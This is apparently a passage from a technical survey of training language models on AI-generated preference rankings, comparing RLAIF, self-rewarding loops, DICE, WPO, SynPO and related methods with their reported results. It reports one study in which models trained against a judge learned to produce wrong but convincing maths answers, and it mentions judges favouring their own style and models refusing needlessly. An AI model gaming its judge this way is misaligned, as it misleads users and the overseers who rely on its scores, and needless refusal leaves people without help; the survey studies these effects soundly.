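For general helpfulness, training a model on a stronger model's rankings has worked about as well as training it on people's rankings, which cost far more. A model can also improve for two or three rounds by training on its own rankings, if earlier training has taught it something about good answers. Developers still need people to rank responses where both models miss the same problems, and where users disagree about what a good answer is.

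### The same responses with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels on the same responses. They had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model at the time, rank pairs from public datasets that people had already ranked. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each for reinforcement learning of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model. The version with AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The experiment didn't use DPO, but people judged the final models, which is rare in this literature.

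| Task and measure | SFT only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: share preferred to the SFT model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: share preferred to the SFT model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they preferred the first model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, so neither kind of label was clearly better. Training on both kinds together did no better than training on human labels alone. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

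The harmlessness result is surprising because PaLM 2 L's labels produced the safer model even though they differed from the human labels on more than a quarter of those pairs. One judge applying one standard may give less noisy labels than many crowdworkers with different standards, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this. Their measure also doesn't penalize needless refusals.

### What agreement with people can show

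People's disagreement with one another limits how often any judge can agree with them. In tests by Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 L with its best prompts matched the human label on 78% of the summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs. The summary annotators agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favors the model, because its summary test included only pairs where the annotators had been confident.

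Suppose each annotator picks the majority's favourite with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 74.5% if $p$ is 0.85. With the same $p$, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single annotator only 85% of the time. An agreement of 78% therefore doesn't mean the judge is wrong on the other 22%.

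Judgments also depend on how they are collected. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores given to single responses with direct rankings of the same pairs, and found that the two disagreed in 60% of comparisons for both people and AI judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotators have no real preference about the complex, value-laden questions that matter most, so their answers may be little more than a product of being asked.

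The largest recent study of AI judges, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they mostly agree on the attributes of a response but weight them differently. In the study, 21 language models compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. Two judges picked the same overall winner in 74% of cases. When they picked different winners, they still agreed on which response had more of a given attribute 86% of the time.

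For each judge, the team fitted weights that predict its overall choice from its attribute comparisons:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) \approx \sigma(b + w \cdot d)$$

Here $d$ lists which response has more of each attribute, $w$ gives the weight of each attribute and $b$ is a constant. In an invented example, response A is more detailed and response B is briefer. A judge with a weight of 1.2 on detail and 0.5 on brevity prefers A with probability $\sigma(0.7)$, or 67%. A judge with those weights swapped prefers A with probability 33%. The fitted weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights were stable across different parts of the data. Gemma-3-27B, for example, had a higher weight on empathy than on correctness.

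Agreement is high on average but weaker on some criteria that often have an objective answer. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer only 66% of the time. Developers can adjust the weights to change the balance between detail and brevity, but this won't make a judge notice a false statement it has missed.

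### Random mistakes and consistent biases

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that people prefer one response with the probability that an AI judge prefers it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts any difference between these probabilities as bias. Whether that difference is random matters a lot for training.

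Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 80% of the time, a score difference of 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry rule. If a judge copies their verdicts but reverses 20% of them at random, the short answer wins 68% of the time. The score difference shrinks to 0.75, so training needs more data but still favours the short answer. Now suppose the judge makes no random mistakes but adds 2 points to the longer answer's score. The difference becomes −0.61, and the short answer wins only 35% of the time. More labels from this judge will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

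The best-known bias of this kind is a preference for longer responses, which people also have. After correcting for length, Lee and colleagues found that neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement over SFT on another dataset they tried. Many AI judges, especially small ones, are also biased by the order of the responses in the prompt. Lee and colleagues addressed this by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the two results.

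A model's preference for its own writing is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a judge gives its own response, and treats the remainder as bias. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on Arena-Hard. The differences ranged from −38% to +90% across models, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. Studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also report that judges favour models from the same family and models that behave similarly.

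This bias does the most damage in cross-source pairs. If GPT-4o ranks its own answer against the target model's, bias toward its own style can determine the label. The bias has less effect when one model wrote both responses.

A separately trained reward model doesn't necessarily judge a model's responses better than the model itself can. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested several judges on 500 pairs of responses written by Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on the same data agreed with GPT-4o on 62% of the pairs, and one trained on 555,000 preference pairs agreed on 66%. Zephyr's own implicit reward, calculated from its probabilities before and after DPO, agreed on 70%. Each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so only the implicit reward's lead over the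 reward model trained on the same data is clear. The team adds that reward models trained on much more data do better across a wider range of tasks.

| Judge | Measured agreement | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73–77% with one another on summaries | Highest | Taste for length, standards that vary between annotators |
| Stronger model | 78% with people on clear summary pairs | One or two long prompts per pair | Order, length, favouritism toward familiar writing |
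| Trained reward model | 62–66% with GPT-4o on Zephyr's responses | Training once, then little per response | Reliance on style, errors that the target can exploit |
| Target itself | 79–82% with people for Llama 2 70B, after training as a judge | No second model needed | The same blind spots as its answers |

The percentages come from different data and can't rank the four judges against one another.

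### Better rankings or a better writer?

Some of the gains that researchers credited to a strong judge arose because the SFT data was weak. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular recipes took their SFT answers from GPT-3.5 and their rankings from the stronger GPT-4. They asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers instead.

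They fine-tuned several base models on a tenth of their prompts and used the rest for DPO. Each preference pair had one response from the model being trained and one from the teacher, which also wrote the SFT answers. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO raised win rates by more than ten points in some cases. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, adding DPO improved results little or not at all. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

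An artificial choice problem with 100 possible actions shows how this can happen. The teacher's actions fell around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than training on ranked pairs of the student's own actions. The rankings followed the true reward, but they couldn't favor good actions that the student never took.

The experiment may be biased towards SFT. Sharma and colleagues used the same model to rank the pairs and to evaluate the trained models, so that the two standards would match. GPT-4 therefore evaluated models trained to imitate GPT-4, and Claude evaluated models trained to imitate Claude. Each may have scored its own style too highly.

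The researchers limit their claim to AI judges. People usually find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, so human rankings may reflect a higher standard than human-written SFT data. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more compute than writing one, because it has to read both. The base models had received at most a brief round of SFT, so the result is little evidence about a target model that already writes answers close to the judge's.

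### Why a model can learn from ranking its own answers

A model can teach itself by ranking its own responses if it recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed measuring the gaps between a model's abilities to write answers, tell good ones from bad ones and explain what is wrong with them.

A simple calculation shows how large the gap must be. Let $p$ be the share of the target's answers that are right, and let $a$ be the probability that the judge prefers the right answer when a pair contains one right and one wrong. Treat all right answers as interchangeable, and all wrong ones too. Pairs of two right or two wrong answers then teach nothing. The margin that best fits the mixed pairs is $\log[a/(1-a)]$, so at DPO's optimum the new share $p'$ satisfies

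$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If beta is 1 and 30% of answers are initially right, a judge that is correct on 70% of mixed pairs would raise that share to 50%. A judge that is correct on 50% would leave it unchanged. A judge that finds the usual mistake more convincing than the truth, and so is correct on only 30%, would lower it to 16%. The formula applies to any judge, so self-ranking works when $a$ is above one half on the target's own answers. A shared blind spot is a kind of question for which $a$ is below one half.

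Lee and colleagues improved models with feedback from a smaller judge and from the starting model itself. When they replaced PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS as the judge of summaries, the judge's agreement with people fell from 78% to 63%. But people still preferred the resulting model to the SFT baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with the larger judge, a difference that could be due to chance. For helpful dialogue, the starting model scored each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

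The limit of self-ranking is clearest when the model doesn't explicitly judge its responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model. If each round reached its optimum with beta at 1, the new probability of every response would be proportional to the square of the old one. With three possible answers at 50%, 30% and 20%, one round would raise the first to 66% and lower the second to 24%. This improves the model without outside help if the first answer is right, but makes it more confident in a mistake if the second is right.

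### Two self-ranking methods, round by round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues prompted the model being trained to score its own responses. It gave each response up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They used these scores to build the preference pairs for each round of DPO.

| Llama 2 70B | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Accuracy as a judge, against human rankings |
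|---|---|---|
| After SFT, with examples of judging | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-ranked pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge, although the new pairs contained few examples of judging. The win rates are not corrected for answer length, which more than doubled on average over the two rounds. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts followed the same trend. The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning.

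Much of the model's judging ability came from outside the model. Before it was trained on the examples of judging, its rankings matched human rankings on 65% of pairs. With a different scoring prompt, they matched on 27%.

DICE, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, needs no judging prompt. It starts from a target that has already been through DPO and uses the change in each response's probability as the reward:

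1. The target writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The method scores each response $y$ by

$$r(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current target, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the model from before the last round of DPO, $|y|$ is the length in characters and $\alpha$ is a penalty.

3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A search sets $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.
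4. DPO trains the target on a mixture of these pairs and pairs from the original dataset, and the process starts again.

The first term is large for responses that the last round of DPO made more likely. If the labels followed this term exactly, without the penalty, and beta stayed the same, the next round's optimum would repeat the last round's change. For example, if a type of answer had become twice as likely relative to the others, its relative likelihood would double again. DICE therefore extends what the target learned from earlier preference data to answers that the data didn't contain.

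The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two targets that had been through DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Training after the first DPO | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
| Self-ranking by prompt | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |

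Zephyr started at 12.7% and Llama at 18.2%, so DICE gained 8.0 and 9.4 points, most of them in the first round. Neither model had been specially trained to judge, which puts self-ranking by prompt at a disadvantage compared with Yuan and colleagues' procedure. Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are also too coarse to separate good answers. They chose beta for every method based on AlpacaEval 2 performance, so all the figures may be somewhat too high.

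The length penalty mattered most. After a round on its own pairs, Zephyr reached 18.9% with the penalty but only 13.3% without it, when the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Doubling the penalty lowered the result to 14.4%. Replacing half of the pairs with original ones made almost no difference in the first round (19.0%) but gave the best result over two rounds.

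The pairs that DICE replays come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 ranked the responses, though Chen and colleagues describe the pairs as human preference data. DICE's implicit reward also comes from DPO on that dataset. The method, which they describe as independent of external feedback, therefore reuses GPT-4's judgement without needing new rankings.

### Why the gains stop

Neither method has shown continued improvement. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of DPO, and Chen and colleagues saw no steady gains beyond three rounds.

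One cause is that the target's worst answers improve along with its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated self-ranking by prompt for four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar. They also proved that the difference between the two responses' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their representations, so DPO learns almost nothing from a pair when that distance is close to zero.

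Their fix takes the two responses in each pair from different stages of training. The current target and the original SFT model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current target scores them all. The current target's own highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of all 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more responses. The best of these replaces the chosen response if it scores higher. The current target then trains on the improved pairs.

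With about the same amount of computing, two rounds of this method gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7% for ordinary self-ranking. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard, against 21.5. The method's drawback grows with each round, because the model being trained comes to make the original model's mistakes only rarely, and making already unlikely responses even less likely does little good.

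Keeping the responses far apart doesn't help if the judge ranks them wrongly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, restricting their reasoning and using a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but a hidden check against the correct answers showed that accuracy stayed at 20%. The models had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. Zhou argues that a judge that sees a finished answer rates how plausible it is, and that training then rewards plausible mistakes.

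The gap between pass rate and accuracy reached 74 percentage points, out of a possible 80, because 80% of the answers were wrong. The gap has less room to grow when a model is nearly always right. A reward that removed the judge's dependence on the answer shown kept false passes at zero throughout training.

Other repairs try to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge mathematical reasoning one step at a time, because scoring whole answers works poorly there. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the different reward models inside one language model to agree. This removes contradictory labels, but several internal judges can still make the same mistake.

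### Sending a few pairs to people

A developer can combine judges within one dataset. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labels everything first, and people then label a small, targeted share. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o alone matched human preferences on 74.7% of pairs, and adding human labels for 6% of the pairs raised this to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. That 88.0% is well above the rate at which annotators of Reddit summaries agreed with one another, so the test labels may have been more reliable than one person's judgments.

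Miranda and colleagues (2025) studied which comparisons to send to people. Their method, HyPER, predicts how good a reward model would be if trained on each possible mixture of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best prediction, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026). Miranda and colleagues tested HyPER on reward models and on picking the best of several responses, but left open whether the benefit carries over to DPO.

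Human judgement can also guide the AI judge through its instructions. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, the developers gave language models nearly the same written guideline as their human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs. Examples don't always help. When Lee and colleagues added eight examples to a detailed prompt, PaLM 2 L's agreement with people about summaries fell from 77% to 70%.

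A few hundred labels can be enough to adjust a judge. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute comparisons but reweighted them to fit the labels in each dataset. The labels came from people, AI judges and benchmark criteria, and average agreement with them rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges they compared. With all the labels, fine-tuning was better for three of the four.

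Human comparisons can sometimes teach a model preferences that stronger models lack. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human comparisons of advertisements placed inside chatbot answers. Qwen3-8B was the worst of the tested judges at predicting people's choices, but after DPO on the human comparisons it did significantly better than frontier models that were only prompted. The improvement was larger for unlabeled advertisements, where the judge had to work out how the placement would affect a reader.

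Cheap labels can also come from a language model's internal activations. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labeled preference pairs with a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations. Human evaluators preferred DPO models trained on the probe's labels to those trained on random labels, but models trained on the original labels did better still.

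### Whose preferences the target learns

When users disagree, the judge that agrees with the most users can misrepresent their preferences. Suppose 60% of users want a blunt answer to a medical question and 40% want a cautious one. A judge that always picks the blunt answer agrees with a random user 60% of the time, the highest rate possible, but its labels make it look as if everyone prefers the blunt answer. DPO will then push the target model as far toward that answer as the training settings allow. A judge that picks each answer as often as users do agrees with a random user only 52% of the time, but its labels show that users are divided.

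Safety judgements raise the same problem less obviously. When two of the judges tested by Cao and colleagues picked different winners, they still agreed 92% of the time on which response was more harmful. They often disagreed instead about how much harm should count against other qualities. A developer who picks a judge also picks that balance, usually without seeing it written down. The balance of qualities differs between existing datasets too. Preferred answers tend to be wordier in Nectar, a set of AI-ranked responses, and less wordy in another benchmark.

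A model that ranks its own responses keeps whatever balance it has already learned. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model might become safer as its judgement improves, but they ran no safety evaluation. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's biases can pass to the model being trained and grow stronger there. They regard trained human experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

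Even with human labels, someone has to decide which people to ask about which pairs. *Who Should We Listen to More?* treats this as a question of welfare. People label a limited number of selected comparisons, an AI judge labels the rest, and DPO trains the target model on both. The method measures how well the resulting labels represent the preferences of different types of user. A human label adds little if the AI judge already predicts that person's group well, but it can change what the model learns if the judge predicts the group badly.

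## How can the two kinds of data be combined, and how does one choose?

A developer can combine a stronger model's responses with the target model's own by using them in successive rounds of training, mixing them in one dataset, or joining them within a single response. The gains reported below come from target models with at most 9 billion parameters, and other models, not people, judged the results.

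### External data first, own data after

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of data is to train in two rounds. The developer trains the target model on external pairs, has it write new responses, gets a judge to rank them, and then trains it again on the resulting pairs. The second round uses no external text, but after the first round the target writes responses that it seldom wrote before, so the judge has better ones to choose from.

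In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Zephyr ended 11 points higher when trained on the pool first than when trained on its own responses first. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, did best without the pool.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between support expansion, where training lets the target model produce useful behaviour it would otherwise rarely produce, and policy reshaping, where training improves its choices among behaviours it already produces. On this reading, Zephyr needed support expansion before it could benefit from policy reshaping. However, these terms describe the result without predicting it, and Zhao and colleagues say DPO on a fixed dataset is usually policy reshaping.

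### Mixing the sources in one dataset

Pan and colleagues sampled responses from their 8-billion-parameter target model and added them to external UltraFeedback data as rejected responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Chosen responses | No own data | 10% own | 20% own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low quality | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

Adding a small share of the model's own data gave a gain of nearly five points when the chosen responses were good, and doubling that share gave no further gain. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was under two points. It may be even smaller, because the paper lists the baseline for poor responses with the same reward score as its medium-quality group, which reached 26.7% without any own data. With the best chosen responses and 10% own data, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 1.4 points,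 while the truthfulness score fell by 1.9.

Pan and colleagues limited the model's own data to 20% of the mix because earlier work, including that of the Tülu 3 developers, had linked heavy reliance on such data to unstable training. That limit can't apply to all models, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it both improved a great deal when trained only on their own pairs.

Another way to combine the two sources is to score their responses to each prompt together and use the scores to build a preference pair. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sampled five responses from the target model, added one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. A response that scored 5 or 6 could become the chosen one, and they picked the rejected one at random from those scoring at least one point lower. They dropped prompts that yielded no such pair. GPT-4 Turbo's response could be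 the rejected one, unlike the GPT-4o answers in the safety experiment of Wang, Chen and colleagues.

With ordinary DPO, this mixture raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 to 44.2%, compared with 28.2% using the standard UltraFeedback pairs. Mistral 7B reached 37.9%, compared with 20.6%. Mixing doesn't account for all of the gain, because the external model that wrote responses and the judge that ranked them also changed. GPT-4 Turbo wrote part of the new data and ranked all of it, and it is also the baseline and the judge on AlpacaEval 2.

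### Weighting external pairs by familiarity

Zhou and colleagues' main proposal, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), keeps the external responses but reduces the influence of those that the target would be unlikely to write. Imagine sampling pairs from the current target without end and keeping only those that the dataset happens to contain, because only those have a label. Each pair would turn up in proportion to the probability that the target writes both responses. WPO skips the sampling and puts that proportion into the loss:

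$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma(m)\,\big]$$

Here $m$ is the implicit reward margin and $w$ is the weight of a response. The probability of a whole text is too small and too variable to serve as a weight, so $w$ is the consistency weight that Wang, Li and colleagues later used to measure familiarity. With the averages they found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a pair of the model's own responses would have a weight of about 1.02, and a pair written by Qwen2.5-72B would have a weight of about 0.36.

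On the standard UltraFeedback pairs, replacing DPO with WPO raised Llama's win rate from 28.2% to 33.8% and Mistral's from 20.6% to 24.4%, averaged over five runs. When the weight was not adjusted for the target model's confidence at each token, Mistral reached only 22.0%.

The paper's best-known figure, 48.6% for Llama, depends more on the data than on the weighting. DPO on UltraFeedback scored 28.2%. The mixed data added 16.0 points, the weighting added 1.6, and restoring the dropped prompts with their original UltraFeedback pairs added the last 2.8. Combining the sources did help, since the mixture still beat external data alone and the model's own data alone for both models when Zhou and colleagues used WPO throughout.

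Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting by one response at a time. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse, and in most settings worse than DPO. They conclude that the rejected response should come from the target model, and that it matters less whether the chosen one does. Without a judge, following that advice produces the cross-source pairs that gave some of the highest attack success rates in the safety experiment. Zhou and colleagues ran no safety test, and they note that UltraFeedback doesn't cover safety.

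The weighting can also reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 75.8% before training, 75.1% after DPO on the mixed data and 66.7% after WPO on the same data.

In a later test, Wang, Li and colleagues combined one response from Qwen2.5-72B with four from the model being trained, then trained with WPO. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 72.3% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 68.4% with DPO on its own pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 36.1%, against 48.1% with DPO on its own pairs, and its Arena-Hard score fell below its score before training. They suspect that WPO made Llama forget earlier abilities. Llama did almost as badly on AlpacaEval 2 when they applied WPO to another dataset, so the mixture was not the only cause. But the same model had done well in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the training settings or the choice of external model matter.

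### Responses that both models write

A response can go wrong in its first few words. If the target opens with a refusal or a vague remark, it will seldom recover, even if it could have continued a better opening well. InCo-DPO, the method of Wang, Li and colleagues, therefore takes only the opening from outside:

1. Qwen2.5-72B writes the first two to eight tokens of a response.
2. The target continues from there to the end, at a slightly lower temperature than usual so that its choices stay typical of it.
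3. After five such responses to each prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scores them, and DPO trains on the best against the worst.

In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a particular event and the target declined to give one. When the response had to begin with "A few years ago", the target described an event in detail. The team had also found that the score of a response's first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the score of the whole response. Responses shorter than 100 tokens inflate that figure, because their two scores are identical.

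The borrowed openings raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with DPO on the model's own pairs. Gemma-2-9B-it gained 3.5 and 4.0 points. Gemma's responses with borrowed openings scored 0.150 on average, close to the 0.151 of Qwen's complete responses, and their familiarity was 0.90, against 0.91 for Gemma's own responses. Openings by Athene-70B gave 70.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.2% for Athene's complete responses. The reward kept rising as openings grew to about 50 tokens, but openings of two to ten tokens gave the best win rates.

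Part of InCo-DPO's lead may come from tuning, because the team searched for its best opening length and learning rate but used published settings for training on the model's own data. The team also didn't test safety. Openings can improve responses by turning needless refusals into answers, but a compliant opening to a harmful request could teach the target model to comply.

The target model can also rewrite a complete external response. When Gemma rewrote Qwen's answers in its own words, the new responses kept Qwen's full reward of 0.151 but had a familiarity of only 0.68. Training Gemma on them with DPO gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 68.4%, no better than training on its own data. WPO, which gives less weight to unfamiliar wording, raised the score to 75.7%, the highest in the study. However, the results of rewriting depend heavily on the instruction. An instruction that worked well for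 Gemma could make Llama produce responses that scored lower than those it wrote without an external response.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, trained the rewriter instead of prompting it. Their method, SynPO, starts from 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Each round has four steps:

1. The current target answers the 18,000 prompts. A copy of the original model learns to turn these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's.
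2. The current target answers 50,000 new prompts, which another trained copy of the original model has written from random keywords.
3. The rewriter improves these answers. The improved answer becomes the chosen response, and the original model's answer becomes the rejected one.
4. A small reward model discards pairs without a clear difference in score. The original model then trains on all the pairs collected so far, using the DPO variant SimPO.

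GPT-4 Turbo contributes only a learned direction of change, from what the target model writes towards what GPT-4 Turbo would write. None of its own text appears in the preference pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None after SFT | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Standard UltraFeedback pairs | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Own samples with a reward model, four rounds | 11.6 | 14.2 |
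| Own samples with self-ranking, four rounds | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| SynPO, one round | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0 | 32.1 |

Self-ranking is the fairest baseline for SynPO, since Dong and colleagues gave it the same 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers for SFT. SynPO trailed self-ranking after one round but led by seven or eight points after four. On Arena-Hard, both models' scores fell by about a point in the fourth round, so the method may have been near its limit.

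Two features of this setup call for caution. First, the rewriter learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge for AlpacaEval 2. Second, the rewriter writes every chosen response and the original model writes every rejected one. The reward model can only remove pairs, so in those that remain, knowing which model wrote a response is still enough to tell whether it was chosen. The same is true of the training sets that did worst on safety.

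### Outside judgement without outside text

A stronger model can contribute without writing anything. In the usual own-response design it ranks what the target has written, and each pair then yields a single verdict. On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues described in 2024, yields a verdict on every token. The target writes a response, and the stronger model, called the teacher, computes the probability that it would have given each token at that point. The training signal for the token $y_t$ is

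$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the target and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. Suppose the target gave a word a probability of 0.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is −3.4 and training pushes the word down, at exactly the place where the response went wrong. Averaged over the target's own samples, the sum of these signals is the negative of the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between target and teacher, so the method is mode-seeking.

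This removes the teacher's text from training, but the target still learns the teacher's style, because the teacher's probabilities reflect its habits of wording as well as its knowledge. A ranking of two of the target's own responses passes on mainly the judge's preferences. The method also requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, and it is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. If the target never comes near a good answer, the teacher can only mark the errors in what the target wrote, without showing it a better answer.

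Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, do the reverse: they keep every external response and change the label. They began with a puzzle. DPO with fresh samples usually beats DPO on a fixed dataset, even when the judge of the fresh samples has learned only from that dataset and so adds no new information. In their tests, a separate preference model judged responses more accurately than the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO on the same data. (Chen and colleagues had found the opposite for Zephyr, with GPT-4 as the standard, so this may depend on the model.)

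Their method, DP3O, passes the preference model's judgement to the target without new sampling. A preference model built on the same SFT checkpoint as the target learns from the existing pairs. It then gives each pair a probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response really is better, and the loss replaces the certain label with a softer one:

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,t\log\sigma(m) + (1-t)\log\sigma(-m)\,\big]$$

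Ordinary DPO is the case $\alpha = 1$, where the loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. With a softer label, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the target $t$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the preference model gives the chosen response a 70% probability, $t$ is 0.76 and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.15. If the probability is only 30%, $t$ is 0.44 and that margin is slightly negative, so training treats the label as a probable mistake. The method therefore uses the external text unchanged but limits how strongly the target can push on any one pair.

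In a controlled test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model defined the true preferences and judged the results for Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Method | Average win rate | Win rate with 30% of labels reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed data | 63.3 | 49.1 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O, fixed data | 68.0 | 59.6 | 1.55 hours |
| DPO, three rounds of fresh samples | 72.7 | 54.4 | 2.67 hours |

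Zhang, Zhou and Cai call DP3O comparable to DPO with fresh samples, but with clean labels it closed only half the gap to that method. DP3O's advantage is clearer with bad labels, where DPO with fresh samples did worse because it treated the errors of a judge trained on wrong labels as certain. On UltraFeedback, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B, which are modest gains for a method that requires training a second model.

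The methods make different demands for each prompt:

| Method | External text in the pairs | New samples from the target | New judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| External first, own after | Whole responses, first round only | Two, second round only | One comparison |
| WPO on existing pairs | Whole responses, weighted | None | None |
| WPO's mixed data | One response in six | Five | Six scores |
| InCo-DPO | Two to eight tokens | Five | Five scores |
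| SynPO | None, but GPT-4 Turbo's answers train the rewriter | One, plus a rewrite | Two scores |
| DP3O | Whole responses | None | One probability |
| On-policy distillation | None | At least one | One probability per token |

### A test before training

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* proposes a test that picks a source without training on either. It assumes that the judge's preferences describe an ideal writer, and that the better training source is the one closer to that writer. The experimenters call it boundary measurement, because it should show which side of the boundary between their two training stages a target is on. For 100 prompts it works as follows:

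1. Take two responses by the target and two external ones for each prompt.
2. Have the judge compare each own response with each external one. That makes four comparisons per prompt and 400 in all.
3. Divide the number of comparisons that the own responses win by 400.
4. Below 0.5, train on the external data. Otherwise, train on own data.

(One table caption in the paper defines the score as the share won by the external side, which contradicts both the algorithm and the results.)

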